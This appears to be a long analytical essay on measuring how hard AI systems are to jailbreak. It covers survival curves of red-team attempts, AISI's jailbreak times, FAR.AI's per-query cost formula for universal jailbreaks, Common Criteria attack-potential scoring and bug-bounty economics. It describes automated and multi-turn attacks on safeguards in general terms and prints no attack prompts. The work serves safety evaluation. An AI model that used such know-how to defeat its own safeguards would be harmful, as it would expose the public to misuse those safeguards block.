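The average success rate can fall over time even if no computer becomes harder to break, because attackers tend to break the weaker ones first. Suppose attacks succeed at a constant rate of 0.5 per hour on half of a group of systems and 0.01 per hour on the other half. The average rate at the start is 0.255. After ten hours, attackers have broken nearly all the weak systems, and the average among the survivors is 0.014. Violation rates over repeated attempts fall for the same reason when some goals are easier than others.

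Holm's data measure calendar time, and a given computer may not have been under attack for much of it. They also include only detected intrusions. They are therefore strong evidence against assuming a constant rate across many different systems, but are of little use for estimating how many hours of work a break-in takes. The student experiments measured something closer to working time, but had far fewer attackers.

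### Survival curves and unfinished attacks

Medical researchers use survival analysis when some patients never experience the event being timed during a study. The methods transfer easily to red teaming, where the event is the first successful attack and a system "survives" until then.

The survival curve, *S*(*t*), gives the probability that a system remains unbroken after *t* hours of attack. The hazard is the success rate at a given moment among attacks that have not yet succeeded. If the hazard is constant, *S*(*t*) is the exponential curve above. If a tester stops before succeeding, the result is censored, meaning the time-to-compromise is known only to be longer than the time the tester spent.

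Suppose six testers separately attack the same AI system, each with a budget of 20 hours:

- A succeeds after 2 hours, B after 4 and D after 9.
- C stops after 6 hours to work on another project.
- E and F use all 20 hours without success.

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the survival curve from such data. At each success, it multiplies the current estimate by the share of the remaining testers who did not succeed at that moment.

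| Time | Testers still attacking | What happens | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6 | A succeeds | 5/6 = 83% |
| 4 hours | 5 | B succeeds | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 6 hours | 4 | C stops | 67% |
| 9 hours | 3 | D succeeds | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |
| 20 hours | 2 | E and F stop | 44% |

C's six hours are evidence that the system can resist six hours of attack, but not about what would have happened later. The estimated chance of a break within 20 hours is 56%, slightly higher than the 50% (three in six) who succeeded, because C might have succeeded with more time.

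The restricted mean is the average number of hours the system survives within the 20-hour limit. It equals the area under the survival curve up to 20 hours, which here is 11.9 hours. The curve can't give the true mean, because nobody knows when E and F would have succeeded. The easiest mistake is to average only the successful times. That gives 5 hours, which is too low. Counting the censored times as successes gives about 10 hours, which is still too low because C, E and F would all have needed longer than they spent.

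Dropping the failures can even make a better system look worse. Suppose the developer fixes the weakness that D found, and D then fails for the full 20 hours. Only A and B still succeed, so the mean time to success falls from 5 hours to 3. The restricted mean correctly rises from 11.9 hours to 14.3.

Assuming a constant hazard gives a simpler estimate of about one success per 20 hours, since the testers had three successes in 61 hours. But six testers are far too few to check whether the hazard is the same in a tester's first hour as in the twentieth. They are also too few for a precise survival curve. A standard 95% confidence interval for survival at 20 hours runs from 7% to 78%.

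The method also assumes that testers who stop early would have been as likely to succeed, had they kept going, as those who continue. This is reasonable if C stopped because of an unrelated project. If C stopped after running out of ideas, the estimate will make the system look easier to break than it is. A log should therefore record why each tester stopped.

### Counting strategies instead of hours

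Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, applied survival analysis to attacks on AI agents, measuring time by the number of attack strategies tried. They tested 44 harmful tasks, each written in four ways. For each of the 176 versions, an automated attacker tried up to ten strategies, with up to ten conversation turns per strategy, and stopped at its first success. A run with no success after ten strategies counted as censored.

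Averaging the paper's results for English prompts with and without hints about the agent's tools, the attacker succeeded on about 85% of versions against Qwen3-Next, 68% against DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% against Gemini 3 Flash, 44% against GPT-5.1 and 29% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures give no credit to a model for holding out until the ninth strategy. Talokar and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD). If *D*(*s*) is the share of goals that the attacker has achieved by strategy *s*, then

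RMJD = *D*(1) + *D*(2) + … + *D*(10)

Two models can each fail on half of the goals within ten strategies and still have different RMJD scores. If the first model's failures all come at the first strategy, *D*(*s*) is 0.5 throughout and its RMJD is 5. If the second model fails on another 5% of goals with each new strategy, its RMJD is 2.75. A higher score means earlier or more frequent failures. In the actual tests, RMJD ranked the five models in the same order as the success rates at ten strategies, so it didn't change which model appeared safest. It could change that result where two models' curves cross.

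Because Talokar and colleagues gave every unsuccessful run the same ten strategies, the Kaplan–Meier curve in their study equals the share of goals achieved so far, which is success at *k* with each strategy counted as an attempt. The two would differ if some runs had ended early, for instance because of a crash or a spending limit. The study's confidence intervals may be too narrow if they were calculated as though the 176 task versions were independent, since four wordings of one task probably succeed or fail together.

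Talokar and colleagues used survival analysis to compare the hazard for the same task in different languages, with English as the baseline. A hazard ratio of 2 would mean that each new strategy had about twice the chance of producing the first success as in English. The 95% interval for the ratio was 1.18 to 2.08 for Urdu attacks on Gemini 3 Flash and 0.44 to 0.74 for Telugu attacks on Qwen3-Next. The conversations suggest that Qwen3-Next used its tools badly in Telugu and failed to complete the tasks, so its lower ratio doesn't show that it refused more often.

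A strategy is a more uniform unit than an hour, at least within this study, because the same program writes every strategy and each has the same limit on turns. Strategies from another laboratory could be much better or worse, so strategy counts are no more comparable across studies than hours are across teams.

### AISI's times to jailbreak

AISI has published the best-known times for jailbreaking frontier AI systems. In tests on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, an expert red-teamer needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one system and seven hours for another. The two systems were released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. AISI defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works across a range of malicious requests. To count, the attack also had to get answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

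The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the difference between model generations as "a roughly 40-fold improvement". Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, but the two times measure different tasks. For the first system, the expert found and applied an attack that was already public, so the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. For the second, the expert had to develop a new attack, which took seven hours. The increase is a real improvement for the developer, but it doesn't show that inventing an attack became 40 times harder.

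AISI doesn't state how many testers attacked each system, or whether any failed to break it. If the figures come from one tester per system, chance could account for much of the difference. In that case, assuming a constant success rate per hour for each system, the 95% confidence interval for the observed ratio of 42 runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. The second system was probably harder to break, but "40-fold" is a very rough estimate of how much harder.

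Davies, who leads AISI's red team, called time "a pretty rough metric" in a talk and said the team was working on better ones. He also showed that the time depends heavily on the attacker's goal and the developer. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Some developers' recent models took about 30 minutes, while others' took about five hours. Reporting a single time for a model would hide the difference between types of request, which is as large as most of the improvement that the government celebrated.

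More recently, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports that breaking OpenAI's newest chatbot took about six hours, apparently in the same test. The six hours apply to the safeguards before OpenAI updated them, and AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

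The six-hour test and the earlier seven-hour test covered different harms, so the similar times don't show that safeguards had stopped improving. Biology had the strongest safeguards in 2025, and Davies's ten minutes for other requests suggests that other areas had much weaker ones. The same team might have needed much less time for cyber requests a year earlier, in which case six hours would be a large improvement. The published times can't confirm this because they include no earlier cyber result with the same requests and definition.

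### What an hour contains

The assumption that an hour of an attacker's time is worth about the same from one month to the next is less plausible for AI than for computer security, where researchers could at least hope it was true. AI attack methods change quickly, and a program can do much of the attacking.

Attackers learn during a test and between tests. An expert who has spent two years breaking one developer's models starts a new test well past the learning phase. Davies reports that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has responded with more sophisticated attacks. If the team's methods improve but a jailbreak still takes six hours, the safeguards must have improved too, but a reader couldn't tell from the hours alone.

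The time needed to break a safeguard can drop suddenly once someone shares a working attack. A jailbreak that took seven hours to invent may take the next person ten minutes to copy, until the developer blocks it. Time-to-compromise figures therefore need a date and a list of the attacks the tester already knew. For a safeguard meant to stop novices, the time to find a working attack online may matter more than the time an expert needs to invent one.

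Automation makes testing hours harder to compare, because an hour in which one person types 30 messages is hardly the same amount of effort as an hour in which a program sends 10,000. The New York Times describes AISI's testers using a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a system that had refused them. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI also uses intensive automated red teaming to find universal jailbreaks.

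Automation also makes it unclear when to start counting time. Suppose a team spends 200 hours building an attack program and then uses it to break ten systems in one hour each. The time per system is one hour if the team leaves out the time spent building the program, and 21 hours if it divides that time evenly among the ten systems. If the first system had been the only target, the time would have been 201 hours. All three figures are defensible. The one-hour figure applies to an attacker who already has the program, and the 201-hour figure to one who has to build it first.

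Teams cause a similar problem. If the success rate is constant, ten people working independently for two hours have the same chance of at least one success as one person working for 20 hours. But if everyone needs three hours to learn how the target behaves, the ten people will probably achieve nothing, while the one person has 17 useful hours left. Hours pooled across many people, such as the total logged in Anthropic's bounty programme, can't be used to tell these cases apart. Reporting only the fastest member's time is worse, because a larger team makes the same system look weaker. If ten people each need 20 hours on average, at a constant rate, the first success will come after two hours on average.

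Timing the same testers on a reference model as well would help show whether a shorter time reflects a weaker target or a faster team. The testers would also need to log their working hours separately from the hours a program ran unattended, because the two can't sensibly be added together, although both cost money. They would also need to record the number of queries.

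## Measuring effort in money and rated difficulty

A person's working hours and a program's queries both cost money, so a study can combine them into one dollar figure. FAR.AI did part of this on its AI Security Leaderboard by pricing the queries an attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its headline prices were about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security, instead scores an attack in points across five kinds of effort.

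### FAR.AI's formula

Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who already has FAR.AI's kit of jailbreak components and tests random combinations, or candidates, one at a time. The attacker tries each candidate on eight harmful requests and drops it unless it works on at least four. A candidate that passes this screen gets a longer test, which brings its total to 103 attempts, and the attacker stops as soon as one candidate passes. The expected cost is

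price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × near-duplicate correction

or, in symbols,

cost = *c* × [*K*₁ + *s*(*K* − *K*₁)] × (*N*/*W*) × *R*

The price per attempt, *c*, is the average API charge, which depends on the developer's prices and the length of the prompts and answers.

The attacker makes an average of *K*₁ + *s*(*K* − *K*₁) attempts per candidate, where *K*₁ is 8, *K* is 103 and *s* is the share of candidates that pass the screen. If 5% pass, the average is 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts, compared with 103 without a screen.

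*N* is the number of candidates in the pool, and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests. If 20 candidates in 1,000 would pass, the attacker needs to try about 50. At ten cents per attempt, with no near-duplicates, the expected cost is about $64 with the screen and $515 without it.

The last factor, *R*, raises the cost when the successful candidates resemble one another. For each pair of candidates, FAR.AI divides the number of components they share by the number of different components in the two together, leaving out any that every candidate has. If *wᵥ* is the chance that candidate *v* passes both tests and ρᵤᵥ is the overlap between *u* and *v*, then

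*R* = Σᵤ Σᵥ *wᵤwᵥ*ρᵤᵥ / Σᵥ *wᵥ*²

Suppose ten candidates are certain to pass and all others are certain to fail. If none of the ten overlap, *R* is 1. If every pair overlaps by one half, *R* is 5.5, so the estimated cost is 5.5 times as high.

Timm and colleagues argue that ten variations on one trick are a single weakness, which is harder to find than ten separate ones. But their attacker tests candidates in random order, so the expected wait for a success depends on how many candidates work, not on how similar they are. Correcting for similarity therefore makes the estimated effort too high for this attacker. Similarity would be more useful as a separate figure, because a developer may block all ten jailbreaks by fixing the weakness they share.

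The confirmation test has a smaller problem. FAR.AI chose 103 attempts so that the test would have a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak that works on only 75% of requests and an 80% chance of accepting one that works on 85%. Meeting those targets requires about 85 successes, but 78 is enough under the formula, so a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests would pass more than a third of the time.

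### The price in each domain

These are FAR.AI's estimates for an attacker who uses the screen and for one who gives every candidate the full test:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
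| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Screening candidates makes the search for a jailbreak five to eleven times cheaper where one exists. FAR.AI calls safeguards weak if the cost is below $500, moderate up to $5,000 and strong above that. Grok's safeguards in four domains are therefore weak if the attacker screens candidates and moderate if the attacker doesn't. Gemini's cyber safeguards are moderate with screening and strong without it.

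The headline figures of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are simpler averages. FAR.AI divided its total spending on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini. The totals must have been roughly $3,700 and $5,000. These averages count any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, whereas the prices in the table are for a jailbreak in one chosen domain.

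FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, does not account for this difference. It describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok in every domain tested, but FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5. It also gives a price of $24 for cyber, which it calls Grok's weakest domain, but in the table cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed, at $206. The near-duplicate correction is the most likely reason for the reversal, since many similar cyber jailbreaks would lower the simple average but raise *R*.

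### How much the assumptions matter

Timm and colleagues recalculated each model's median price across the five domains using different screens. With a screen of eight requests and a pass mark of one half, the median was $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. A three-request screen lowered these to $122 and $285, and a 30-request screen raised them to $323 and $979. With no screen, they were $925 and $3,300.

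The price of breaking Grok varied by a factor of almost eight across all the screens, and the price of breaking Gemini varied by a factor of almost twelve. Gemini always cost 2.3 to 3.6 times as much to break as Grok, so the relative price is much more reliable than either price alone. Grok was the cheapest model to break under every setting.

In another check, FAR.AI raised the threshold, the share of requests on which a jailbreak must work, and the estimated cost oddly fell. A higher threshold should make the attacker search longer, but the formula also shortens the confirmation test, from 142 attempts at a threshold of 60% to 25 at 90%. The savings from the shorter test evidently exceed the added cost of the longer search.

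All these checks use the same attacks and results, so they show only that the ranking doesn't depend on the details of the cost formula. A different pool of attacks could still produce a different ranking.

### What "more than $14,200" means

If no candidate works, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI therefore sets *W* to about 3, because *N* failures in a row give 95% confidence that at most about 3/*N* of the whole pool would work. With 1,000 candidates, this means an average of at least 334 candidates per success.

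The bound therefore depends on how many candidates the testers tried. With the same model safeguards, the calculation would have given $142,000 if FAR.AI had tested 10,000 candidates without success, and $1,420 if it had tested 100.

The $14,200 figure is also a bound on the average cost, so Timm and colleagues claim too much when they write that they are 95% confident an attacker "will have to spend at least $14.2k". If three candidates in 1,000 worked, an attacker with $14,200 would have a 63% chance of finding one that worked, and a 10% chance of finding one within the first $1,500.

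The bound is the same for Claude and GPT in all five domains and for Grok and Gemini in biology, with and without the screen. This is odd because *c* is supposed to be specific to each model, and developers charge different prices. The screen should also lower the bound by a factor of up to 13, because when almost no candidate passes it, an attacker who screens makes about eight attempts per candidate instead of 103.

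For Grok in biology, $14,200 appears to be far too high. FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on random attacks against Grok across all five domains, and only part of that on biology. A $3,700 search that finds nothing supports a bound of about a third of that, or $1,200. FAR.AI tried each candidate on at least 40 requests, so each attempt on Grok cost at most nine cents. Even without the screen, 103 attempts on each of 334 candidates would cost no more than about $3,100.

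FAR.AI may have used one bound for every model, calculated for an attacker who doesn't screen and pays about 41 cents per attempt. If 41 cents is roughly right for Claude Fable 5 and almost none of its candidates passed the screen, the bound for an attacker who screens would be about $1,100. That is five to eleven times Grok's price in the domains where Grok failed, rather than over a hundred times. FAR.AI could settle this by publishing the price per attempt for each model. The raw counts of universal jailbreaks don't have this problem.

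### Attacks outside the pool

Even a correct bound would apply only to random combinations of FAR.AI's components. FAR.AI's own expert, choosing from the same components, succeeded against Gemini 26 times as often as random combinations did. An attacker using other methods, such as the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out, could pay much more or much less. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

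A low success rate for one kind of attack can reveal little about the rate for another. In Cisco's results, single-message attacks succeeded at similar rates against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%). When the attacker could continue the conversation, the rates rose to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% for GPT-5.4, more than twice as high.

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but the UK AI Security Institute had developed one for cyber requests in six hours. OpenAI updated the safeguards after the Institute's test, so the two groups may have tested different systems. Even so, a bound from FAR.AI's pool is not a reliable estimate of the minimum cost to an expert.

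### What the price leaves out

FAR.AI's price covers only API charges. It excludes the work of building the kit, the wages of anyone who guides the search, and the cost of replacing accounts that a developer closes, so the announcement presents the figures as a measure of difficulty, not as market prices. A bounty, by contrast, has to be high enough to persuade people to spend their time on the work.

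The dollar cost of a jailbreak can also change when the safeguards don't. If a developer halves its API prices, that cost halves too. A good filter can lower the cost per attempt, because a request blocked before the model answers uses no output tokens. Claude Fable 5's API blocked all of FAR.AI's plain harmful requests this way. Testers can avoid both problems by reporting the expected number of attempts alongside the dollar cost.

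### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

Laboratories that certify products under the Common Criteria rate the effort behind an attack as its "attack potential". The rules are in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). Evaluators give points for five factors and add them up:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | at most 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks, 4 for up to a month, 7 for up to two months, rising to 19 for more than six months |
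| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 means an attacker with basic potential could succeed. The next bands are enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19), high (20 to 24) and beyond high (25 or more). A higher total means the attack is harder, which is better for the product's maker.

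The bands also limit how much testing is required. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators don't have to test vulnerabilities that would need a higher attack potential than the chosen level. A product can therefore be certified as resistant to attackers up to a stated level without any implication that nobody could break it. The note also requires a new search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more have passed before the final report. A similar rule would suit AI tests, since a jailbreak can spread online in much less than 30 days.

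### Scoring an AI attack

Suppose an experienced red-teamer takes four days to find a universal jailbreak for a chatbot that anyone can use. The red-teamer relies on public documentation, an ordinary account and a laptop. The attack scores 1 for time, 6 for expertise and 0 for each of the other factors. The total of 7 is in the basic band.

FAR.AI's random search against Grok would fall in the same band. It would score at most 1 point for time, perhaps 3 for a proficient user, and 4 if its tools count as specialised equipment, for a total of 8. The scale would therefore rate a cheap automated search as slightly harder than four days of expert work.

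The time factor is too coarse for AI as well. The AI Security Institute needed ten minutes for one of its two biology jailbreaks and seven hours for the other, and both times fall in the lowest part of the scale. Even if our red-teamer had needed two months, the total would be 13, which is still only enhanced-basic. A public chatbot gets few points on factors that can add many for a smartcard or a locked device, because anyone can reach it from home.

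Evaluators would also disagree about some of the points to give the same jailbreak. If the developer closes suspicious accounts, one evaluator might rate the window of opportunity as moderate (4 points). If the red-teamer used a custom attack program, the same evaluator might call it specialised equipment (another 4). Those ratings would raise the total from 7 to 15, two bands higher.

Better tables could fix some of this. EURO-MILS, a European project on systems that keep software components separate, calls the general methodology technology-independent and suggests its own definitions and values for the five factors. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a separate guide for secure hardware, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025). A version for AI could divide time into minutes, hours and days, and distinguish access through an ordinary account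 from access to the weights.

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) rates the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it, partly because someone may publish a script, and then adds the two scores. According to a comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices, the time an attack takes can add up to 6 points to the score for finding it and up to 10 to the score for repeating it.

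Jailbreaks need the same distinction, but it would be better to report two separate scores than to add them, one for the effort of inventing the jailbreak and one for the effort of using it once it is public. GlobalPlatform notes other difficulties that also apply to AI systems: connected devices receive regular patches, remote attacks matter more than physical ones, and the methodology hardly considers attacks with several parts.

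### A rating for jailbreaks

AI developers have begun to design ratings of their own. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It has four factors:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth: how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
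- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Evaluators add the scores and convert the total into one of five levels, from informational to critical, each several times more serious than the one before. They may raise the level if the scores understate the danger, but may not lower it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum has since proposed a rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The proposed rating resembles CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws.

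Anthropic's scale includes how much the attacker gains, which FAR.AI's price and the Common Criteria points both omit. In one of its examples, a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak is serious if no other tool can find the flaw yet, but it rates zero today because every scanner detects it. The jailbreak could take the same effort in both cases.

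A total can hide the difference between a dangerous jailbreak that few people could find and a milder one that is already public. Evaluators can raise the level, but this helps only if they notice the problem. The rating also describes one known jailbreak, so it doesn't measure how hard it would be to find another.

A dollar price is the better measure for comparing models that face the same automated search. A program can calculate it from logs, and it distinguishes Grok from Gemini, whereas Common Criteria points would put both in the lowest band. A rated profile is better for judging who could carry out an attack, because $102 in API charges doesn't include what a person without FAR.AI's kit would need. Neither total is much use without the number of attempts, the price of each, the hours worked, and the skill and tools involved. A reader can calculate a price or assign points from these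 components, but can't reconstruct the attack from $102 or 7 points.

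## What attackers are paid, and what bug-bounty records show

FAR.AI's price covers what an attacker would spend on queries. Testers' pay also affects who takes part, which goals they choose and when they stop. Software companies have long paid outsiders for reports of security flaws through bug-bounty programmes, whose records show how much the results depend on the rewards.

### How payment rules change the count

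Suppose a tester has 100 attempts to spend on ten goals. The first 19 attempts fail. The twentieth breaks a goal with a jailbreak that works half the time on three of the goals and never on the other seven. What the tester does next depends on the payment rule:

| What earns money | What the tester does next | Breaks / attempts | Violation rate | Goals broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every break | Repeats the jailbreak on the same goal 80 times | 41 / 100 | 41% | 1 of 10 |
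| The first break only | Stops | 1 / 20 | 5% | 1 of 10 |
| Each new goal broken | Breaks two more goals in four attempts, then fails on the rest | 3 / 100 | 3% | 3 of 10 |
| A universal jailbreak only | Does the same, but has nothing to submit | 3 / 100 | 3% | 3 of 10, none reported |

The violation rate ranges from 3% to 41%, even though the tester, the model and the jailbreak are the same in every row. Counting goals instead of attempts doesn't solve the problem, because the number of goals broken also depends on the rule. Under the last rule, a developer who reads only the submitted reports will conclude that the tester found nothing, because the three partial failures appear only in the logs.

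A tester on a flat wage earns the same whatever strategy they use, so the violation count depends mostly on their instructions. This makes the results easier to interpret, although a tester paid by the hour may have less reason to persist with a hard goal. When pay depends on rank, each tester's effort depends on how the others are doing. A tester with a safe lead can stop early, and one who is far behind may give up.

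### Chrome and Firefox

Google and Mozilla ran bug bounties for their browsers, Chrome and Firefox, at the same time but under different rules. Google paid between $500 and $10,000 per flaw and Mozilla paid a flat $3,000, according to Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs*. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, found that Google had spent about $580,000 over three years on 501 bounties for Chrome, while Mozilla had spent about $570,000 on 190 for Firefox. Chrome's average payment was therefore about $1,160, well under half of Firefox's.

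Chrome paid 2.6 times as many bounties as Firefox, but the number of bounties depends on how many people looked for flaws as well as how many flaws there were. The chance of a large reward may have drawn more people to Chrome. Finifter and colleagues found far more flaws rated critical in Firefox, which they attributed to a difference in the browsers' architecture. Bounties accounted for only 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

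Both programmes were cheap. Network Computing quotes the researchers' estimates of $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with about $500 a day for one member of a browser security team. Most people who earned a reward earned only one, and bounty hunting typically paid less than a full-time job. A bounty can cost a company much less than paying for all the time spent searching, because people who find nothing aren't paid.

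### Where researchers go, and who finds the flaws

The number of reports a bounty receives usually falls after its launch, which could mean that the product is getting safer or that participants have left. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. After an initial peak, the discovery rate fell roughly in proportion to *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the time since launch, so the rate at ten weeks would be about 40% of the rate at one week. Not every programme followed this pattern, and Twitter's discovery rate stayed almost constant.

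A single researcher's returns from one programme fell quickly. The chance of finding a *k*-th flaw was proportional to *k*^−1.85, while the total reward up to that point grew as *k*^1.40. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff proportional to *k*^−0.45, which at the tenth flaw is 35% of its level at the first. Across all programmes together, the same calculation gives a payoff that rises slowly, as *k*^0.19. Researchers therefore had a financial incentive to move to other programmes, and they did. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme.

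Maillart and colleagues also found that a programme with twice as many researchers received slightly more than twice as many valid reports. They suggest that each person brings different skills and soon runs out of flaws that those skills can reveal. If that also holds for jailbreaks, ten hours from each of 20 people may find more than 200 hours from one person, and a bounty that is receiving few new reports may only need new participants.

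A small group of people also makes a large share of the discoveries. *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors*, by Zhao, Grossklags and Chen, analysed 16,446 reports by 3,254 people on Wooyun, a Chinese platform. According to Peters's *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures* (2015), 191 of them (6%) made about half of the reports, averaging 43 each. The other 3,063 averaged about three each, but they found more of the unusual kinds of flaw. Wooyun mostly rewarded people with prestige at the time, so cash prizes can't fully explain the concentration. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) describes a similar pattern in paid programmes, where a few people file the most and best reports and earn most of the money.

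The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of the strength of the attack in AI red teaming. If six of the best people in a contest of 100 are busy that month, the number of breaks could fall by half, even with the same models and prizes.

### Paying only the first finder

Many bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw. This saves money but discourages duplicate reports, which are useful evidence. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) examined more than 2,600 software vulnerabilities and found that 12.7% had more than one independent discoverer. The share was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses the probability of rediscovery to measure how hard a flaw is to find.

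Duplicates can also help to estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If one team finds *n*₁ jailbreaks, a second team independently finds *n*₂, and *m* are the same, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Suppose two teams each find 20 jailbreaks. If they have ten in common, the estimated total is 40, of which the teams have found 30. If they have only two in common, the estimated total is 200, of which they have found 38. The second result is much more worrying, although the teams found only eight more jailbreaks.

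An estimate of the total number of jailbreaks based on the overlap between two teams' findings is usually too low when some jailbreaks are easier to find than others, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. Teams that copy from the same public sources will also overlap more, which lowers the estimate further. Even so, a red team that discards duplicates loses information it has already collected.

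### The price of a flaw as a measure of security

In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed using a market to measure security. A company would offer a reward for a flaw and raise it until somebody sold one. If nobody sells a flaw at $5,000 but somebody does at $20,000, the price of breaking the product lies between the two. A product whose flaws cost $20,000 would then be more secure than one whose flaws cost $2,000, even if both have flaws.

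The price of a flaw reflects the labour and skill needed to find it, but it measures difficulty only under conditions that are hard to meet. Capable people must know about the offer, trust the buyer to pay, and have no better use for their time or better buyer for the flaw. The buyer must define a flaw precisely, and two products can be compared only if their definitions match. There must also be enough competition that people don't withhold flaws while waiting for the reward to rise.

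Andy Ozment treated the last problem as one of auction design. In the version that Maillart and colleagues describe, the reward starts at *R*₀ and grows by a fixed amount ε per day, so that after *t* days it is

*R*(*t*) = *R*₀ + ε*t*

Only the first person to report a flaw receives the money, so anyone who waits risks losing it to a rival.

This price depends heavily on competition. Suppose someone has a flaw whose reward, *R*, rises by about ε a day, and believes that a rival has a constant chance *h* of reporting it on any given day. Waiting a day gains about ε but risks losing *R* with probability *h*, so the owner should wait until the reward reaches ε/*h*. If the reward rises by $100 a day, the owner should hold out for $10,000 when *h* is 1%, but sell at $1,000 when *h* is 10%. The same flaw therefore sells for ten times as much in the less competitive market, although it was no harder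 to find.

Higher rewards may also attract less extra effort than the theory requires. Agyemang cites an estimate that the median price elasticity of supply for bug-bounty reports is between 0.1 and 0.2. At that elasticity, doubling the reward would increase the number of valid reports by only 7% to 15%. If AI red-teamers respond similarly, a developer who doubles a prize and receives no more reports has learned little about the model.

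### When AI writes the reports

Most of these records describe people doing their own searching and writing. AI agents can now do both, so comparisons of bounty totals from before and after 2025 need to account for them. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid between $10 and $30,485. The agent that was best at finding flaws without a hint used OpenAI's o3, now a very old model. With up to three tries per task, it succeeded on 12.5% of the tasks, worth a total of $3,720 in bounties.

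The number of submissions was a poor measure even before programs could write reports. HackerOne reported that 54% of submissions were invalid, before it began to filter them more actively in 2015. When a program can write a plausible report in seconds, a surge in submissions may reflect more flaws, more people, or one person with an agent. Schechter had suggested making testers pay the cost of processing their reports. That would deter careless submissions, but it would also deter many honest testers, and a bounty is informative because people take part.

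Organizers of AI red-team contests must also choose whether to allow unattended agents. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan launched a $300,000 contest in October 2026 whose rules require a person to direct each AI agent. Its results will therefore describe people working with agents. An attacker who lets hundreds of agents run unattended could do better or worse.

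### Anthropic's bounty for a universal jailbreak

The best-documented AI bounty tested a prototype of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports 800 applications through HackerOne and 405 invitations. It estimates that 183 participants were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had about two months to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the filters on, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

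An answer earned credit if its score on a list of expected details was at least half the average score for a model without safeguards. Each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions.

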